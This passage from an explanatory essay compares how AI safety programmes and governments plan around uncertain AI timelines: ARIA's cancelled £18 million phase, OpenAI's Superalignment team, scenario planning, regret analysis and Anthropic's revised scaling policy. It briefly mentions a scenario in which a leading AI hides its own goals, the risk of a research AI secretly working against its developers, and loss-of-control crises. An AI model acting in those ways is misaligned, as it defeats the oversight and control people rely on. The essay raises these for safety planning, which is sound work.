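- applications, such as running power grids or planning clinical trials

Dalrymple expected this kind of research to open up new options in 3 to 10 years, and contrasted it with AISI's more immediate work for policymakers. He also hoped it would persuade rival countries and companies to use the most powerful AI only behind gatekeepers until it was safe to use without them. He thought they might agree if the restriction lasted less than 15 years and they could get more than 5% of unrestricted AI's economic value in the meantime.

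His figures correspond to this formula:

share of value kept = γ^T + α(1 − γ^T)

*T* is the length of the restriction in years, α is the share of AI's value that people can still get during it, and γ = 1/1.0533 is the yearly discount factor. With *T* = 10 and α = 16.9%, a country would keep about 66% of the total value. With 30 years and 3%, which he thought reflected how people saw the approach at the time, it would keep about 23%. His diplomatic argument therefore depended on how long the research would take. It also assumed that the number of actors with the most dangerous AI would stay small enough for an agreement to matter.

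### The £18 million phase

ARIA started with theory. Its first call opened in April 2024 and offered up to £3.5 million for the first year, split among 10 to 16 awards (Innovate UK Business Connect, *Safeguarded AI*, 2024).

The machine-learning phase came later, in two stages. ARIA's April 2025 call, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), offered up to five teams a share of £1 million to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. In June, ARIA invited applications for a single £18 million award, including from teams that had missed the first stage. The winner would be a UK non-profit working throughout 2026 and 2027, with at least £3.6 million in conditional pledges from other funders.

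The theory teams were due to deliver the full specification for the modelling language in September 2026, and the software teams were due to finish building the tools in August or September 2027. That left the winner only about four months with finished tools before the programme ended. The applications teams had to deliver working products or pilots by the same deadline.

Applicants also had to measure how well off-the-shelf AI did on each of the phase's objectives, then predict the effects of their own work and of general AI progress by the end of 2027. This requirement was sensible because the £18 million would buy very little if ordinary models were likely to provide most of the improvement anyway.

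### Stopping before the award

In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he had expected for its date. METR's measurements had also exceeded expectations. He now thought that many of the capabilities he had wanted the new organisation to develop would arrive soon without it.

Dalrymple told ARIA's chief technology officer and Nora Ammann, the programme's technical specialist, that he would probably choose none of the applicants. The technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple hadn't realised this was possible so close to the application deadline, but he quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive.

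This account is plausible, though it comes from the people who made the decision. ARIA hadn't published a numerical forecast of what models would be able to do by late 2025, so outsiders can't calculate how far off its expectations were. They also can't rule out that the applications were weak. Dalrymple had said in the original plan that it was an open question whether the phase would attract strong enough participants, and ARIA had warned applicants that it might fund nobody. ARIA might have gone ahead despite the same evidence about AI progress if one applicant had been outstanding.

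It is also unclear how much of the cancelled work AI companies have since done. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan from May 2026, Ammann gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6 rewriting a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a job that would take human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. That is good evidence of progress in writing code, but much weaker evidence that AI can prove that a neural network will keep a power grid stable. Ammann warns that finding such a proof directly may not be feasible.

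### Where the money went

ARIA moved the £18 million into tooling, to broaden the tools and deliver them sooner. Ammann says the programme changed partly because of the pace of progress and partly because international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with its software.

The applications work changed too. ARIA says on its *Safeguarded AI* web page that AI progress had disproved its hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". (Dual-use AI can serve both harmful and beneficial purposes.) The hypothesis was about deployment as well as capability. A gatekeeper can stop a grid operator's own AI from causing a blackout, but it won't stop a criminal who uses a different AI to break into the grid. ARIA cancelled its next call for applications to physical infrastructure and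 made cybersecurity the priority.

An earlier American military research programme had already used mathematical proofs to prove security properties of software. That software withstood long attacks by professional testers, including attacks on a manned helicopter. But the effort needed to write the proofs grew quickly with the size of the system, and ARIA hopes AI will reduce it.

By December 2026, ARIA was accepting cybersecurity proposals continuously and reviewing them every quarter. Funded teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks each system they build. The cancelled award would have lasted about 13 of those cycles.

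ARIA kept the contracts, funding and objectives of the existing tooling teams, let the first applications projects finish, and left the end date at 2027. Dalrymple became a technical adviser and Ammann took over as director. (The applications work now has the label "TA2", which used to belong to machine learning, so the same label means different things in older and newer documents.)

The new plan still relies on assumptions about AI's trajectory. Ammann lists as an open question whether ARIA should assume that frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. She also doesn't know how quickly AI-assisted proofs will spread from cybersecurity to other kinds of engineering.

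### What the early assumption cost

The direct cost was small, since ARIA had set aside only up to £1 million for the first stage, less than 2% of the programme's budget. Applicants also lost time, because a full proposal could run to 50 pages and needed pledges from outside funders.

The harm from the delay is harder to estimate. About 21 months passed between the original plan and the announcement, and the tooling teams might have hired more people if ARIA had given them the £18 million from the start. The winning organisation was also supposed to take over maintenance of the finished software, so the cancellation left the programme without a planned maintainer. In May 2026, Ammann was still working out how to maintain the software after the programme ends.

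ARIA could change course easily mainly because it hadn't signed a contract. If it had changed course six months later, it would probably have had to deal with a new non-profit, its staff and its other funders. It also helped that ARIA had split the phase into stages and told applicants in advance that it might make no award. ARIA also let the people running the programme make a large decision quickly, before they had a complete replacement plan.

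The tooling was worth having on either trajectory. Faster progress made the machine-learning team look redundant, but it gave a proof checker more potential users, because AI agents can write proofs and submit them for checking. This is a practical version of the argument in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that AI could continue work people have started.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

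OpenAI's Superalignment team ended for a different reason. In *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), OpenAI said that superintelligence could arrive within the decade. It gave the new team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, four years to solve the core technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a person, then use huge amounts of compute to scale up its work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches new team to tackle superintelligence alignment*.

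OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* promised 20% of the compute the company had "secured to date", over four years. That was a fixed amount, so its share of OpenAI's total compute depended on how fast that total grew. If the total doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 compute would equal only 1.25% of the total four years later.

OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, about 10 months into its planned four years, as both leaders left. Fortune (2024) reported that the team had never received the promised compute, citing half a dozen people familiar with its work.

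The forecast can't explain this. The four-year deadline was July 2027 and the decade had more than five years left, so nothing that happened by May 2024 could have shown that either date was wrong. If Fortune's sources were right, OpenAI failed to keep its commitment, and a perfect forecast of AI progress wouldn't have given the team any more computing power. The research may have continued after the team ended, because OpenAI had said from the start that it expected other teams to contribute.

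| | Safeguarded AI's machine-learning phase | Superalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Planned period | Start of 2026 to end of 2027 | July 2023 to July 2027 |
| Promised resources | £18 million | 20% of compute secured by July 2023 |
| What happened to them | ARIA moved the money to tooling | The team reportedly never received the compute |
| Was the forecast wrong? | Yes, according to ARIA | Too early to tell when the team ended |

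Anyone studying a failed safety programme should check whether it received its planned resources before blaming its timeline. A programme can also have both too few resources and a mistaken timeline. For example, a company that falls behind its competitors may take computing power away from safety research, and its managers may then say the research had become less urgent.

### Google DeepMind's stated assumptions

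Google DeepMind avoided planning for a single date. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), its plan for preventing severe harm from AGI, rests on five assumptions:

- companies will keep developing frontier AI within the current paradigm
- AI will continue to improve after it matches the best humans
- nobody knows when very capable AI will arrive, and it could be soon
- AI that automates research could speed up further progress
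- capability will rise fairly smoothly as developers add compute and research effort, without large sudden jumps

The last assumption, continuity, is about how progress relates to developers' inputs, such as compute and research effort, rather than to calendar time. A company that increased those inputs very quickly could make very fast progress without violating the assumption.

Google DeepMind expects AI will eventually have to do the vast majority of the thinking in AI safety. People would need efficient ways to check that work and might have little time to make decisions. Safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use, would guide how the company uses AI to speed up its safety research.

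Continuity matters for this plan. Suppose a company can trust one model to check another's work only if the second model's task horizon is at most four times as long. If task horizons double every four months, each checker stays useful for eight months. If they double every month, it stays useful for only two, which is difficult but perhaps manageable. But if a new training method makes the task horizon 16 times as long in one step, the company can't trust any of its existing models to check the new one.

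A large enough jump in capability would therefore leave the company without AI assistants it could trust to study the new model. It would also weaken any safety case based on tests of earlier models, since the new one might behave in ways the earlier ones never did. Protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) from theft depends less on gradual progress, because a company can secure them before it knows what the model can do, but a sudden jump in hacking skill could still defeat defences that were good enough a month earlier.

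Dalrymple described a trend across four or five models, each better than he expected, so ARIA's surprise isn't evidence of this kind of jump. Google DeepMind's plan allows for progress being faster than expected, although its staff would still need to keep up.

### Planning for 2027

Some people have written plans specifically for fast AI progress. In January 2025, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, wrote *What's the short timeline plan?*. He thought it plausible that AI could replace a top researcher at a leading AI company by 2027, and worried that so few detailed public plans existed for this. He described his own as a low-effort post meant to draw out other people's views.

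Hobbhahn's two minimum goals are that companies keep their models' weights secure and that the first AI to greatly speed up alignment research isn't secretly working against its developers. These goals are much more modest than solving alignment in four years. They are meant to get people safely to the point where AI can do much of the remaining research.

A reader of *What's the short timeline plan?* commented that the plan assumes governments won't react in time. The reader found this plausible, but noted that the plan leaves out work that would make the US government more likely to get involved, or more likely to help if it did. The timeline alone doesn't determine the plan, since somebody could agree with Hobbhahn about 2027 and still spend the next two years on policy.

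*Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, written soon after OpenAI announced its o3 model, also plans for AGI in 2027 but includes dated milestones. One was that models would score about 85% on SWE-bench by the end of June 2025. *AI in 2025* (2025) puts two of the best models at 74% that November. Anthropic reported a higher score for one of them, but it was still below 85%, so the milestone was at least five months late.

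An error of five months is small in a three-year plan, and the plan also lists actions that its author considered good in a wide range of cases. But a reader about to leave a doctoral programme because of the 2027 date could have learned within months that progress was slower than the plan assumed.

### The costs of planning too slowly or too fast

If ARIA had gone ahead, the new organisation could have spent up to two years and at least £21.6 million, including the outside pledges, on developing abilities that ordinary models might have gained anyway. Underestimating the pace of AI progress can waste time and money in this way, and it can also lead to late results.

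Planners who overestimate the speed of progress may neglect long research projects, training and new institutions. Neither ARIA nor OpenAI provides an example of this, and the missed SWE-bench milestone shows that one forecast was too fast, but not that anyone was harmed by relying on it. The concern is therefore based mostly on reasoning.

Such cases would be hard to document even if they were common. ARIA could publish an explanation for a phase it had cancelled, but organisations don't publish records of the researchers they didn't train. It is also too early to judge most plans for AGI in 2027. The well-known cases will therefore probably make planning for slow progress look like the more common mistake.

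A couple of cases can't show how often either mistake happens. Estimating that would require a list of safety programmes that began at about the same time, including those that went as planned and attracted no attention, with the assumptions behind each. ARIA's case also can't show that changing course was the better choice, because nobody will see what the £18 million organisation would have achieved.

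Time is harder to recover than money. Suppose a funder stopped paying for new four-year doctorates in 2025 because it expected AGI in 2027. If it realised its mistake and resumed in 2028, it could spend the money it had saved, but the researchers who would have graduated in 2029, 2030 and 2031 would be missing. It might also have less influence, because officials who had rushed through emergency measures for 2027 on its advice would have good reason to doubt the next date it gave them.

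## Scenarios, triggers and other ways to plan without a single forecast

ARIA recovered from a wrong assumption because it noticed in time and hadn't signed a contract. Planners can also try to rely less on any one trajectory from the start, by testing a plan against several possible futures or deciding in advance what evidence would make them change it. The UK government has written two sets of AI scenarios for this purpose, in 2023 and 2026.

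### Five futures for 2030

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives civil servants five scenarios for AI in 2030 to test their policies against. The office worked on them with AISI and published them in June 2026, about three and a half years before 2030, which is within AISI's two-to-five-year window.

The office built the stories from six "critical uncertainties", factors that matter a lot to the future of AI and could turn out very differently:

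- how capable AI becomes
- how many companies and countries have the best models, and who can use them
- whether AI stays under control, and how much it helps criminals
- how widely people and businesses adopt it
- how many workers it displaces
- how well countries cooperate

Each scenario gets a score from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty. Even a 1 for capability means AI much better than in 2026, because the scale covers only outcomes the office finds plausible for 2030.

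| Scenario | AI compared with people in 2030 | Adoption as fast as | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better at a minority of cognitive tasks | Electricity | Little economic growth, few jobs lost, defences mostly keep up |
| Open Frontier | Better at a minority of cognitive tasks | The internet | Many developers compete, and attackers generally outpace defenders |
| Augmented Growth | As good as most people at most cognitive tasks | Smartphones | An economic boom, with people still checking most work |
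| Transformation Economy | As good as most people at most cognitive tasks | Nothing before it | Many office workers lose their jobs, and profits mostly go abroad |
| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Nothing before it | An arms race, and a leading AI system that hides its own goals |

The table's second column shows the three capability trajectories, in which progress slows, continues or accelerates sharply. If progress slows, AI in 2030 completes software tasks that take a person days, and if it continues, AI completes tasks that take a month or longer. Even at METR's slowest doubling time, starting from Claude Opus 4.6, AI would complete month-long tasks by early 2028, so the slow trajectory requires a break from the measured trend. But METR measures the length of tidy tasks that AI completes 50% of the time, and the office says its trajectories aren't extrapolations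 from any single test.

### What three years changed

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) is the earlier set. The office wrote it quickly for the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, but didn't publish it until April 2025.

| 2023 scenario | Closest 2026 scenario | Main changes in score |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | Adoption from 2 to 1 |
| AI "Wild West" | Open Frontier | Capability from 3 to 1 |
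| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Adoption from 3 to 5 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Take-Off | Safety from 4 to 1, cooperation from 2 to 1 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Merged into Take-Off | |
| None | Augmented Growth | New |

Some of these changes are smaller than they look. A 1 for adoption now describes a world in which people already use AI widely but don't let it do much on its own, so Slow Burn's lower score doesn't mean that the office expects fewer people to use AI than it did in 2023. The scores also aren't very precise. Slow Burn gets a 2 for access to models in the office's comparison of the two sets, but a 3 in the scenario itself.

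The Government Office for Science renamed AI Disappoints because it now thinks AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively, since companies could keep finding new uses for existing models even if progress slowed. It also added a fairly hopeful scenario, Augmented Growth, having deliberately left out largely benign ones in 2023.

The office kept all five of its original uncertainties, with some rearranging, and made labour displacement a separate sixth, but it replaced all the evidence and rewrote every scenario. This suggests that a funder could keep the same list of questions for several years while updating the answers much more often. However, the same office drew up both lists and might have been reluctant to abandon its original one.

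### Testing a plan without probabilities

To stress-test a plan, a team assumes one scenario has come true, then asks whether the plan would still meet its objectives and where it would fail. The team repeats this for the other scenarios and looks for changes that would help in several of them. It also decides what to measure so it can tell which scenario is becoming more likely.

Suppose a funder is considering a three-year project to warn doctors when an AI system's advice is unreliable. In Slow Burn, few hospitals would need it. In Augmented Growth, doctors still check most of the AI's work, so the project would do well. In Transformation Economy, the hospital may have no doctor checking the advice. Comparing the scenarios shows the funder that the project assumes somebody reads the warnings. The funder could then ask the team to build a tool that can also halt an automated decision.

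The funder can find this flaw without knowing how likely each scenario is, but it needs some idea of the likelihoods to decide how much the extra work is worth. The Government Office for Science left likelihood out of its report and argues that calculating probabilities can't resolve deep uncertainty. Leaving likelihoods out also has a practical advantage, because a team that hears one future is 50% likely may stop thinking about the others.

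But people tend to bring likelihood back in without noticing. Someone who prefers a plan because it works in four of the five scenarios is treating the scenarios as equally likely. That gives a 40% chance to slower progress, 40% to continued progress and 20% to a take-off, only because the office wrote two scenarios for each of the first two outcomes and one for the last. Adding another scenario about slower progress would change those figures without any new evidence.

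The UK's health department made this kind of choice when it adapted the scenarios, keeping Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off and dropping both scenarios in which progress slows. It reasoned that the important question for health care was how the UK would use advanced AI, not whether advanced AI would exist. This may be right, but the exercise couldn't show what would happen if the department spent heavily on AI that then stopped improving.

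The office expects a few large companies to keep dominating frontier AI, yet in the Open Frontier scenario many companies and countries compete at the frontier. Readers can infer that the office considers that part of the scenario unlikely, but they can't tell how unlikely.

### Expected value and regret

A funder with rough probabilities can compare plans by expected value. If it doesn't trust its probabilities, it can compare them by regret. In this invented example, plan A prepares for fast progress, plan B for progress on trend, and plan C is a mixture that the funder reviews regularly. The numbers measure how much good each plan does.

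| Plan | Fast progress | On trend | Slow progress | Expected value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 5 | 2 | 5.0 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 8 | 5 | 6.4 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5.8 | 2 |

The expected values are based on a 20% chance of fast progress, a 60% chance of progress on trend and a 20% chance of slow progress. For plan B, that gives 0.2 × 3 + 0.6 × 8 + 0.2 × 5 = 6.4, the highest of the three plans.

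A plan's regret is how much less it achieves than the best plan would have achieved in the same future. If progress is fast, plan A achieves 8 and plan B achieves 3, so B's regret is 5. The minimax regret rule picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest, which is C.

Choosing C over B lowers expected value by 0.6, or about 9%, but the funder does twice as well if progress is fast. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much the funder trusts the 20% estimate for fast progress. If the probability of slow progress stays at 20% and that of fast progress rises above 32%, C has a higher expected value than B. Above about 47%, A has the highest expected value of the three. A funder whose advisers give estimates from 20% to 50% for fast progress has a decent case for C, even if it cares only about expected value.

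Minimax regret has serious faults when used alone. A planner using it would still choose C if fast progress had only a 1% chance, and would lose 1.55 in expected value. Adding a bad option can also change the choice. Suppose plan D yields 12 if progress is fast and nothing otherwise. D is a poor plan by either rule, but it raises C's largest regret to 6 and A's to only 4, so the planner would now choose A.

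The example also assumes that the reviews in plan C work. If the funder noticed fast progress too late, C might score only 4 in that future. Its largest regret would then be 4, and A would rank above it.

### Planning around what governments can do

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) proposes starting from what a government would have to do in a crisis. It uses "capability" to mean something the government can do, such as cutting off an AI system's computing power, rather than something an AI can do.

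The UK's plan for pandemic influenza shows how forecasting can fail. Influenza was at the top of the country's risk register from 2008 to 2020. The forecast was partly right, since there was a pandemic, but it was COVID-19, and the government's preparations hadn't allowed for a disease that spread through people without symptoms. An official review later recommended preparing for a wider range of scenarios.

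The method has three steps:

1. Collect scenarios that differ as much as possible. Mengesha and colleagues chose four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. They described each kind with three yes-or-no features, such as whether somebody intended the harm, and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. When several fitted, they took the more severe one.
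2. Rate each government capability in each scenario. Raters first answer three yes-or-no questions: would it help meet a need, could a competent government improvise it in time, and would the response fail without it? They then rate its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3.
3. Choose a rule for ranking the capabilities. One rule counts the scenarios in which a capability is at least moderately effective without the worst level of side effects. A stricter rule counts only those in which it could change the outcome of the crisis.

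In the pilot, the team itself rated 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. All but one of the 13 generally had to be prepared in advance. Loss-of-control scenarios could require as many as 12 of the 13 at once, so a government with only half of them might be unable to respond. Getting institutions to act together and acting jointly with other countries were near the top under most ranking rules. Under the stricter rule, though, getting institutions to act together was decisive in only 4% of scenarios, while containing an AI system already in use was decisive in 32%.

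This is probably the pilot's most useful result, because it shows how a broad capability can seem valuable in every scenario without being sufficient in any of them. The particular rankings are too uncertain to guide spending, as the team says. A full study of 65 capabilities and 28 scenarios would have 1,820 combinations to rate, which is too many for one person, so the team suggests giving each rater a share that overlaps with those of other raters.

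The method also depends on assumptions about which scenarios are likely. An American emergency planning exercise derived its list of capabilities from 15 scenarios, and because 12 of them concerned terrorism, the list was skewed towards it. Mengesha and colleagues accept that leaving scenarios unweighted is also a choice, because the mix of scenarios then acts as the weighting. Their own scenarios fit Take-Off better than Slow Burn. A government can use the method to work out what it should be able to do, but not when to start funding it.

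### Triggers for reassessment

In their RAND review, which language models mostly drafted, Sarma and colleagues recommend "reassessment triggers", observable events that would make planners revisit their assumptions about timing. Two examples are AI completing multi-week software projects without help and AI automating more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to revise plans that assume AGI is decades away.

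Claude Opus 4.6 may already have met the software trigger by rewriting a bioinformatics toolkit, a job that would take engineers several weeks. But the existing program gave the AI an unusually clear target, so one could reasonably argue that it doesn't count as a normal software project.

That kind of argument is one reason Sarma and colleagues warn against treating triggers as trip wires that automatically set off a response. Thresholds are hard to define in advance, and people will disagree about their importance when AI reaches them. AI has already passed professional exams without any single result causing a dramatic change in policy. A trigger that only calls for a meeting is easier to agree on, but the people who meet may decide to do nothing.

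They would also use different evidence for different decisions. Security measures should follow demonstrated capabilities. Help for displaced workers can wait for signs in the labour market, although a government would have to set up the programmes years beforehand.

### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment goes further than a reassessment trigger because it specifies the response. A company might promise that if its model can help a novice make a biological weapon, it will not release the model without safeguards that block such requests. The promise applies whether a model reaches that capability in 2027 or 2035, so nobody has to agree on when it will happen. The commitment works only if a test can detect the capability, the company has enough time to build the safeguards, and the company keeps its promise.

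Anthropic published the first well-known set of these promises in September 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless it had adequate safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had promised to pause if it couldn't put them in place, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

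Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) credits the policy with pushing the company to develop filters that block dangerous biological and chemical content. Anthropic turned on the stricter safeguards for the relevant models in May 2025. But in February 2026, it rewrote the policy and dropped the unconditional promise.

One reason was that the tests didn't give clear answers. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory studies could provide better evidence, but they took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Anthropic introduced the safeguards anyway as a precaution, but found that its uncertainty made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act.

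Anthropic had similar trouble with the threshold for AI that can automate AI research. In February 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached this threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder. The new policy set the threshold at a model that could fit two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of AI progress or the productivity of researchers, and Anthropic had to clarify that it meant the rate of progress. METR later found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, but this doesn't settle whether the threshold has been met, because METR used a different baseline and AI may not have caused all of the speed-up.

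Building the safeguards in time was another problem. In 2023, Anthropic left the measures for its most capable future models largely undefined and hoped to work them out later. By 2026, it thought a single company might not be able to put some of them in place. It cited a RAND report that called the highest level of protection for a model's weights "currently not possible".

If-then commitments still depend on how fast AI improves. Suppose a company needs a year to build a safeguard, and starts when a test shows that a model's task horizon is a quarter of the dangerous length. If task horizons double every seven months, the company has 14 months and finishes in time. If they double every four months, it has only eight.

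Anthropic's other main reason was competition. It argued that if it paused while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to follow some of the industry recommendations only if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. It also blamed slow government action and a political climate hostile to regulation.

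thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many people who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post explaining the change, replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might do so if competitors didn't make similar promises. Both can be right, since a company can follow the wording of a promise while disappointing people who relied on it. Anthropic also said that the situation it feared, with one company pausing while others carried on without strong safeguards, hadn't yet happened. It therefore weakened the promise before the promise became costly to keep.

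The original commitment lasted about two years and five months, so a funder that relied on it for a five-year plan would have lost it halfway through. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) was the fourth update since February. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks that appropriate, but outsiders can't count on a pause.

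A law would be harder to drop, but it wouldn't solve the other problems. Mengesha and colleagues point out that companies' thresholds differ a lot and outsiders have no reliable way to confirm whether a model has crossed one. Laws that make companies report serious incidents also depend on somebody in government being able to act on the reports.

### How quickly planners would have to react

Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments will be too slow if AI starts to transform society in the late 2020s. Anthropic now plans to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. The table shows how much task horizons would grow between reviews at two doubling times, the faster of which is hypothetical.

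| Time between reviews | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 8 times | 4,096 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 64 times |
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 8 times |

Quarterly reviews look adequate at recent rates of progress but not if AI research accelerates sharply. Reviewing more often may also make each review worse. In 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between its tests from three months to six so that staff wouldn't have to rush them.

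Waiting for a review is also only part of the delay, because planners may still have to build the safeguard. If a model can cross a threshold at any time, planners will notice after half the review interval on average. With annual reviews and a safeguard that takes a year to build, the average delay is 18 months. Quarterly reviews would reduce it to 13.5 months, but building the safeguard in advance would reduce it to six months even with annual reviews. On the shortest trajectories, preparation therefore matters more than frequent reviews.

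Sarma and colleagues accept that if AGI arrives within one to four years, as some company leaders expect, much of what they recommend may come too late. They conclude that governments should start immediately with whatever they can do quickly. Mengesha and colleagues suggest two inexpensive steps: choosing in advance which institution would lead the response to each kind of AI crisis, and checking whether officials have working contacts with AI companies and allied governments. In the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and the COVID-19 pandemic, people built similar networks of contacts only after the crisis had begun.
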